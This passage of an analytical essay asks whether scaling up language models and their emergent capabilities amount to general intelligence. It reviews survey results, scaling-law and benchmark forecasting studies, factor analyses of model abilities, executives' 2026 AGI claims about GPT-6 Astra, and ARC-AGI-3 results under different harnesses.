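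In the survey Landymore reports on in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The question covered current approaches in general, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about large language models. Respondents were not asked whether AGI was possible or how soon it might come, so someone who expected AGI within five years through a new method could have answered "very unlikely".

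The great improvement in models since then does not show that the majority was wrong. If "current approaches" meant next-token training on ever more text, much of the later progress came from other methods. If it included reinforcement learning and tools, which some developers were already using, the progress is evidence against the majority's view, but would refute it only if it led to AGI. The respondents may not all have meant the same thing.

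Scale and method are also hard to separate because each makes the other more effective. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and a larger one will usually succeed on more problems. Suppose that a small model scores 5% on a test and a large one 15%, and that reinforcement learning raises the small model to 10% and the large one to 75%. Scale alone added 10 points and reinforcement learning alone added 5, but together they added 70. The other 55 points came from using both and can't be credited to either one alone. If the developer released only the final model, outsiders couldn't calculate this breakdown.

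Some forecasters count on better methods as well as scale, as Aschenbrenner did with "unhobbling". They can fairly cite the progress since 2025 as evidence, but a trend in training compute doesn't show whether researchers will keep finding such methods.

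## Can new capabilities be forecast from smaller models?

Premise 4 is the prediction that more scale will bring the missing capabilities. Researchers can test smaller predictions of the same kind by measuring a series of small models, forecasting a larger model's performance, and comparing the forecast with the result. Such forecasts work well for average loss and for some tasks. They are weakest for abilities that none of the small models has, and the forecasting version of the argument depends on predicting those abilities.

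### From compute to loss to test score

A task forecast usually has two steps. The developer first trains small models with increasing amounts of compute, fits a scaling law to their loss and uses it to estimate the loss of the large model. The developer then fits a second curve, from loss to the score on the task, and extends it to the estimated loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form for the second curve:

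score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants that the developer fits to the small models. In an invented case with a = −5, b = 90 and c = 1, a model with a loss of 2.8 scores 8%, one with 2.5 scores 29%, and the forecast for a large model with a loss of 2.2 is 45%. If the estimated loss is wrong by 0.05, the forecast moves by only two or three points, so most large errors come from the second curve.

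The first step can still go wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters while varying training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Smaller models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers also warn that extending the curve a long way compounds small errors.

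The second step is especially difficult for multiple-choice tests, because the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the resulting errors don't cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was competing with the correct answer, and there may be no opposite change on another question to offset it. As compute grows, models tend to give more probability to both the correct option and the listed wrong ones. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, though they do not know whether that would work.

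Post-training adds another source of forecasting error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ widely after post-training. A forecast based on models trained only on next-token prediction may therefore be accurate for the next model of that kind but not for the post-trained product that people use.

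### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss on a large body of its own code, which was not in the training data. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

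OpenAI also made predictions for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems P, the company found that

−(average of ln(pass rate) over P) = α × C^(−k)

In a hypothetical example, a small model's typical pass rate is 10%, which makes the left side 2.30, and k is 0.2. A thousand times more compute divides 2.30 by about four, which raises the predicted pass rate to 56%. This is how a formula of this kind can use occasional success in small models to forecast frequent success in a large one.

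OpenAI predicted GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI published a graph for. OpenAI reports that its predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

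The method requires every model to solve every problem at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The predictions therefore covered problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. They are good evidence that an existing ability can become more reliable at a predictable rate, but they did not test whether anyone can predict an ability that the small models lack.

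The report also describes a trend that reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome went against the odds. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

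### How many tasks improve predictably?

OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, so its report cannot show how often such forecasts work. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models on several collections of text. They plotted the score on each task against loss and sorted the results into six patterns:

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls | Problem for a forecaster |
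|---|---|---|
| Predictable | It follows the fitted curve | None, if the curve continues |
| Inverse | It gets worse | Better models do worse on the task |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction | The early trend points the wrong way |
| Noisy | It improves, but with wide scatter | Many different curves fit |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to loss | There is nothing to extend |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then climbs in an S-shape | The small models give little sign of the climb |

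Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The usual curve was a poor guide to the other 28, though larger models still scored higher on those in the noisy and "breakthrough" groups. The breakthrough pattern is the closest to emergence as Wei and colleagues described it, but it was only one of five ways a forecast could fail.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models reached better scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared to be ahead, although the test scores had not changed.

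They then compared the earlier study with another that shared some of its training text and tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in model design and question format, and one offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

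The 39% figure is therefore specific to one set of models and tests, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may improve on it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports some progress from training a neural network on the histories of open models, including their past scores and their losses on individual tokens, instead of assuming a curve of a particular shape. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on model families and tasks it had not trained on, but a model's history is most informative once its scores have begun to change.

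### Models with the same loss have similar abilities

Abilities may be more orderly than these forecasts suggest. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints from models with different sizes, designs and training settings. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text and on the correct answers to test questions, and found that a single kind of formula related the two:

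answer loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and on the answers, given its training data. Changing the training data moved the curve a great deal, but changing the model's size or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network of a very different design, had little or no effect. Two models that train on the same data and reach the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests.

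Lourie and colleagues call the link between a model's loss and its capabilities the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss), and say that it holds even when nobody can predict the capabilities in advance. A developer who has seen one model at a loss of 2.2 can use the correspondence to predict what another model will be able to do at that loss, but not what a model will be able to do at 2.0 if none has reached it. Du and colleagues, for example, found the same kind of turning point on three BIG-bench tasks as on MMLU, but a researcher with only the weaker models could not have predicted it from their scores.

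Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the loss on correct answers rather than the share of questions answered correctly. Their formula fitted even on a science test where Mamba never beat guessing, which suggests that the model was improving while its score stayed flat. But predicting when a model will pass the test still requires converting answer loss into accuracy, a step that Schaeffer and colleagues found unreliable.

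For premise 4, these results are a reason to expect more scale to change what models can do, because scale lowers loss and ability depends on loss. But if the training data sets the relation between loss and ability, a missing capability may depend on different data as much as on a larger model.

### Forecasting from models that cannot do the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities on which the available models scored near chance. They described a sudden improvement with a simple formula:

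score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score of a model that cannot do the task. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises linearly as the loss falls further. Forecasting the capability requires estimating E using only models whose loss is still above E.

Their solution was to fine-tune the weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, so weaker models could show the ability, and more examples moved the turning point further. The researchers fitted a curve to this movement:

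E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that a user would put in a prompt. Using versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, they predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to improve on four tests, and each time they came within 0.1 of the true loss.

However, the forecasts did not reach far ahead. Snell and colleagues repeated the predictions with the strongest of the small models removed. They could still predict the turning point on MMLU using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for a test of grammar and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a factor of 4 gives a little over a year's warning, and a factor of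 1.9 gives less than seven months. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so nobody knows whether the prediction was right.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have since made forecasts over a much longer range. They made each problem easier by revealing part of its solution, so that even weak models scored above zero. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked answer, and in another it sees the answer with some words hidden. Scores rose smoothly both with the size of the hint and with scale. Leaving aside the upper and lower limits on the score, their formula is

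score = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where C is the compute, H is the size of the hint and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A bigger hint therefore has the same effect as a certain multiple of compute. After fitting the formula to small models with hints of every size, a forecaster sets the hint to zero and enters the compute of the large model.

In the most ambitious test, the small models chose each token jointly with a stronger model that had the full solution. The researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times more compute would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the typical error from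 21 points to 4.3.

Without hints, an ordinary forecast from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models put the largest model's score on a mathematics competition at nearly 100%, when the true score was 12%. With hints, the forecast was off by 3 points. But the method needs careful data, since its average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points with several random seeds for most model sizes and 10.2 points with only one.

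This is the best evidence so far that forecasters can predict an improvement while scores are still flat, and it weakens the claim that emergent abilities are inherently unpredictable. It is less informative about false alarms, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main results any test on which every model in a family scored zero. They excluded these tests because the correct forecast was trivial, but the same tests would show whether the method predicts abilities that never appear.

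The method also depends on having a correct worked solution for each problem. Such solutions can be obtained for competition questions, but they are much harder to write for a month of scientific work or for running a business. Hints may therefore be hardest to supply for the abilities people most want to forecast. The researchers also expect suitable tests to become harder to construct as models improve.

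### What became of the tasks that every model failed?

Most lists of emergent capabilities include only successes, but Wei and colleagues also listed BIG-bench tasks that no model could do, so a rough success rate can be calculated from their appendix. Among the tasks they classified as emergent or flat, there were 87 on which every model before PaLM had scored near chance. At least one version of PaLM beat chance on 42 of these (48%), and no model did on the other 45. Predicting that the next large model would beat chance on each of the 87 tasks would have been right about half the time.

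Larger scale could account for only 28 of the 42 successes, or about a third of the original 87. On the other 14, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM had already beaten chance with slightly less compute than GPT-3 used. Beating chance is also a low standard, as PaLM's result on Word in Context showed.

The 45 remaining tasks are a good test of the forecasting version, since Wei and colleagues called them candidates for future emergence. Models have since passed some of them, often after a change of method. In "navigate", one of the 45, the model must decide whether a list of steps would bring a walker back to the starting point, so guessing gets half the answers right. The largest PaLM model scored 55.3%. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that a short period of further training with a different objective raised this to 67.0%. It also raised the average score on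 21 difficult tasks from 64.3% to 67.7%, though the score on one task fell by almost six points.

On other tasks, models improved when the prompt changed. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater, and it includes six of the 45. According to the project description reproduced by ecosyste.ms, chain-of-thought prompting produced sudden improvement on several tasks whose scores had otherwise stayed flat as models grew. With this technique, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, did so on 17. By early 2025, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks.

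So some flat curves had reflected a limit of the test rather than the model. Scale still contributed, because chain-of-thought prompting helps only large enough models. But a forecaster who looked only at the original curves would have had no reason to expect improvement in 2022, and scale alone does not explain that improvement.

A few tasks were unsuitable for the models. Performance on eight of BIG-bench's 13 visual reasoning tasks did not improve with model size, and Wei and colleagues point out that language models were not designed for visual reasoning. Some of these tasks represented pictures as rows of keyboard characters. Developers have since built models that accept images directly, which removes the obstacle but does not show that a larger text-only model would have overcome it.

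These cases do not give a success rate for all 45, because the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard are not a random sample. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) shows how misleading such a selection can be. Across all of BIG-bench, a small version of GPT-3 did better than a Google model with 2 billion parameters, but an estimate based on BIG-Bench Hard put the Google model ahead.

The same study predicted BIG-bench scores from records of other models and tasks. Most of its accurate predictions could draw on a closely related model or task. Some of its failures were "false positives", in which the method predicted an emergent ability that did not appear. A forecast that models will gain every ability they lack can be wrong only in this way, so a record that includes only the abilities they gained will always seem to support it.

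### If jumps are unpredictable, what do past jumps show?

If new capabilities appear unpredictably, GPT-3's success at addition gives little indication of whether a larger model will learn to manage a project for a month. Earlier models' failure at addition proved temporary, but we can't infer from this which present failures are also temporary.

If progress is smooth and predictable, a forecaster can extend the curve for each missing capability. The curve is then the evidence, whether or not the ability once seemed to emerge. Aschenbrenner accepts this and relies on steady trends. The forecast requires every one of these curves to be reliable, but Lourie, Hu and Cho found a reliable curve for fewer than half of the tasks they examined.

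Forecasters can reply that a record of surprises justifies expecting more of them. A gardener who can't say which seeds will sprout may still expect about half of them to. PaLM's 42 successes in 87 are such a record, because the total includes the failures. Forecasters who argue this way avoid the first half of the dilemma, since they predict how many capabilities will arrive without naming them.

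How much a record of unexpected new capabilities supports a forecast of AGI depends on how many capabilities are still missing. Suppose ten are missing, and each new generation of models has a 48% chance of acquiring each one that remains. If the chances are independent, the next generation has less than a one in a thousand chance of acquiring all ten, but the chance that models will have all ten after five generations is about 68%. The record can therefore support a forecast that AGI will arrive eventually much better than a claim that the next model will be AGI.

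The calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the chance stays at 48%. Models tend to pass the easier tasks first, which leaves harder ones for later generations. The missing capabilities may also differ in kind from those tested by BIG-bench, where most tasks take a few lines of text to ask and answer. On the other hand, developers are likely to concentrate on whatever is still missing. The record is some reason to expect more capabilities, but it is not enough to predict how fast the last ones will come.

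Stanford researcher Rylan Schaeffer argues in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that people need not worry about stumbling onto AGI by accident, because "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". On this view, better metrics should give developers advance warning.

The success of hinted forecasts supports this view, since weak models contained usable information about abilities they seemed to lack. But Schaeffer later found that continuous metrics do not make multiple-choice scores predictable, which is a reason for caution. People could also see AGI coming and still have little idea when it will arrive.

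### What current forecasts of AGI rest on

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, works like an average over many tests. It combines benchmarks into one scale by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. The relation is roughly

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where s measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

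In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months' progress at the earlier rate, and the new score was above the trend. Later that month, in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

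The trend is strong evidence that models are improving quickly across many tests. It plots capability against time and combines the effects of compute, data, post-training and longer reasoning, so it is not a scaling law. It is also of little use for predicting particular abilities. If s were 0.1, for example, a gain of 14 points would take a model from 50% to 80% on one benchmark but only from 2% to 8% on a harder one. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, we cannot estimate its difficulty from the formula; we know only that it is too hard for all of them. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so extending the line to 188 in late 2027 does not predict when AGI will arrive.

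Forecasts of AGI therefore need a judgement about what the trend will bring, and they differ partly because forecasters mean different things by AGI. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, so he is predicting that every important weakness will disappear. A rise in average performance supports that prediction only if the weakest abilities improve too.

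Shane Legg's forecast has an earlier date but a more modest target, "Minimal AGI". "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026) reports that he puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Because 2028 was then only about 13 months away, the forecast rests mainly on a belief that current systems are already close. It requires much less extrapolation than Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast, but it depends more on how one judges today's models.

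In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next", the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In such an explosion, AI would speed up the research that improves AI, so progress would be faster than past trends suggest. Separately, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Legg and Erdil could both be right, since a system might match ordinary people at most cognitive tasks years before AI could do every job.

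Patel's change of mind comes closest to the argument from emergent capabilities. Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel is inferring from a surprise in one field that there will be surprises in others, and the inference is stronger the more those fields resemble mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

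## Do the capabilities of current models add up to general intelligence?

Premise 5 is that the capabilities of large models together amount to general intelligence. In the diagnostic version of the argument, this is a claim about existing models, and in September 2026 two prominent executives made it about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A long list of successes cannot show whether they were right, because many separate talents need not add up to one broad ability. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people, and researchers have since applied psychologists' statistical methods to language models.

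### Do a model's abilities rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. To explain this, he proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, for general intelligence. Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in test scores such a quantity could account for.

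Suppose that researchers give many models three tests, in mathematics, history and coding, and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. They rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total 3. They then look for the combination of scores that captures the most variation, called the first principal component. Here it weights the three tests equally and captures 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 of the 3 units, or 87%. For k tests with an average correlation of r,

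share of the first component ≈ (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If the tests were unrelated, r would be zero and the share would be only a third.

Factor analysis in the strict sense first sets aside the variation unique to each test. In this example, one common factor would account for 80% of all the variation and 100% of the variation the tests share. The same data can therefore give 87%, 80% or 100%, so published figures are only roughly comparable.

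Most studies of language models find one dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses models released up to 2025 and cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) both use results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The results Zhu used date from July 2026.

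| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%. By this measure, language models' abilities are more closely tied together than ours.

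Researchers disagree more about how many other factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 models and found three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Larger models were better mainly at comprehension. Instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variation to one factor but keeps three. Maimon and colleagues, whose study Zhu summarises, found eight in 44 tests. The count depends partly on the rule used to exclude small factors.

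The general factor also bears on emergence, because at least some emergent abilities seem to depend on how good a model is overall. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024), three components captured about 97% of the variation in models' test scores. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that these components predicted performance on other tasks better than compute or parameter count did, including on some tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

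Krakauer reports that the general factor has weakened. On four older tests, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group had only four models, and Krakauer warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. Zhu's newer and larger sample still has a dominant factor. The two results are compatible because Zhu analyzed older and newer models together, and any general improvement over time makes scores on different tests rise together.

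### Why a common factor need not be a general faculty

Running speed and vocabulary correlate strongly among children between five and fifteen because both increase with age, yet no single faculty produces both. Release date could similarly explain correlations between language models' abilities, because later models are better at nearly everything.

If two tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date and nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.81 with each other. The real effect of date appears to be smaller. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the two. Date alone would then produce a correlation of only about 0.5 between tests, but the actual average was 0.79. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the main factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.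 Model size also explains part of the correlation between tests. According to Zhu, Kearns found that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation on another leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer lists other possible causes of the correlations. Developers train their models on much the same web text and work to improve scores on the same well-known tests. The correlations could also reflect a real shared mechanism, such as the transformer design or learning by predicting text. Factor analysis cannot distinguish these explanations, because it starts from the correlations, which any of them would produce.

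Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a common factor can arise even from many unrelated skills. If there are 100 independent skills of equal importance and each test draws on 80 of them at random, two tests will share 64 skills on average and have a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8, even though there is no general faculty. This resembles the view of a language model as a large collection of separately learned skills.

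Premise 5 does not strictly require a general faculty. A system with many narrow skills could be just as capable if those skills cover enough tasks. The more serious limitation is that factor analysis describes how models differ, so a task that every model fails contributes nothing to the result. A dominant factor is good evidence that a better model will be better at most of what people already test, but it cannot show whether all the models lack some essential ability.

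Zhu did not find a separate ability for paid work. Four of the twelve tests imitate professional tasks or the use of tools over many steps, and these did not form a factor of their own. Models that did well on academic questions also tended to do well on them. However, under the best-fitting methods, several factors predicted a model's scores on these tests slightly better than one did, so a single index of capability, such as Epoch AI's, probably leaves something out.

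### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He did not define AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

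Brockman was clearer about his reasons, which mostly concern breadth. He connected the "AGI era" to computer use, in which a model operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he explained that AI systems used to need a custom connection to each piece of software, and many programs did not allow one. A model that can operate any program a person can is almost a "universal connector". He also said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, however its memory works.

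None of this is an appeal to emergence. Brockman had wanted an AI that could use a computer since 2015, and OpenAI trained its models to do it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports Brockman's view that AGI came in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment. He came closest to premise 3 in a remark to Stratechery about the written instructions OpenAI's staff had built up to show its models how to do things. He said some of them now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better approaches by itself.

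Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), his post recounted four years of progress from ChatGPT to Astra and gave the number of Nvidia chips used in training, but did not define AGI or offer a test for it. If the post contains an argument, it is that developers kept adding chips and this led to AGI, which is the forecasting version put in the past tense.

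Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, recalls that Huang defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He did not return to this economic test in September, and nobody has yet shown that Astra can pass it. Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips and, in February, invested $30 billion in the company. Because of this interest, his word adds little to the published results, though he may still be right.

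The case for GPT-6 Astra's economic usefulness had a notable gap. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, and the company has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials did not include a GDPval result.

Financial markets offer indirect evidence. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) by about a point. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release raised them very little. Investors evidently did not conclude that machines would soon do most paid work. They could be wrong, though, and a model may be able to do a job years before companies reorganise to let it.

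### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an organisation from the older AGI research community, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) begins by noting that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified one.

Astra's results were strong but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. So the skill Brockman emphasised most was far from perfect.

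The society had no results from Astra itself on other proposed tests. It could cite only earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test and for Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. The Lovelace Test comes closest to emergence, because a system passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The test is hard to apply to large neural networks, because their designers cannot fully explain most of what the networks produce.

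Several of the older proposed tests of general intelligence require a robot. In the Coffee Test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. Astra has no body, so it cannot take this test by itself. That counts against it only under definitions that include physical tasks. Morris and colleagues' scale, for example, does not require them.

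The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The result is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not of Astra's ability to find such a proof. Premise 5 concerns the abilities of a single system, and would be much easier to satisfy if one could take mathematics from one model, driving from another and conversation from a third.

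### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking result at the launch came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they must explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize organisation built the benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns, so the score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. Some people can solve each game, but few play efficiently throughout. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

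Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on non-public games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. OpenAI had found in July, while studying GPT-5.6 Sol, that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of past moves and its own brief notes. When this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off. With this version, GPT-5.6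 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways, at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (notes only) | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
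| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra could reuse its earlier reasoning, the amount of reasoning effort barely affected its score. When it had only its notes, more effort generally helped, although it scored lowest at the low setting rather than with no reasoning. Astra could discover the rules of these games, but it was less good at deciding what to write down so that it could continue later.

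Either score could reasonably be considered fair. People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes them puts the model at a disadvantage that no human tester had. ARC Prize replies that the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and treats every company's model alike. It believes that a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. I would put more weight on the higher score as a measure of how Astra learns a game, since customers use the model with its memory features on. The lower score is a better measure of how robust that learning is.

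With its reasoning kept, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize also observed Astra inventing a compact notation to record where objects were and what to do next.

ARC Prize nevertheless says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new, and leaves out many other aspects of AGI. Walsh doubts that any single test could cover them all.

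Some critics also question the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints in October that Astra's records depended on heavily optimised prompts. The software around the model clearly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3, but letting a model keep its reasoning gives it no hints about the games.

### Measuring models against an educated adult

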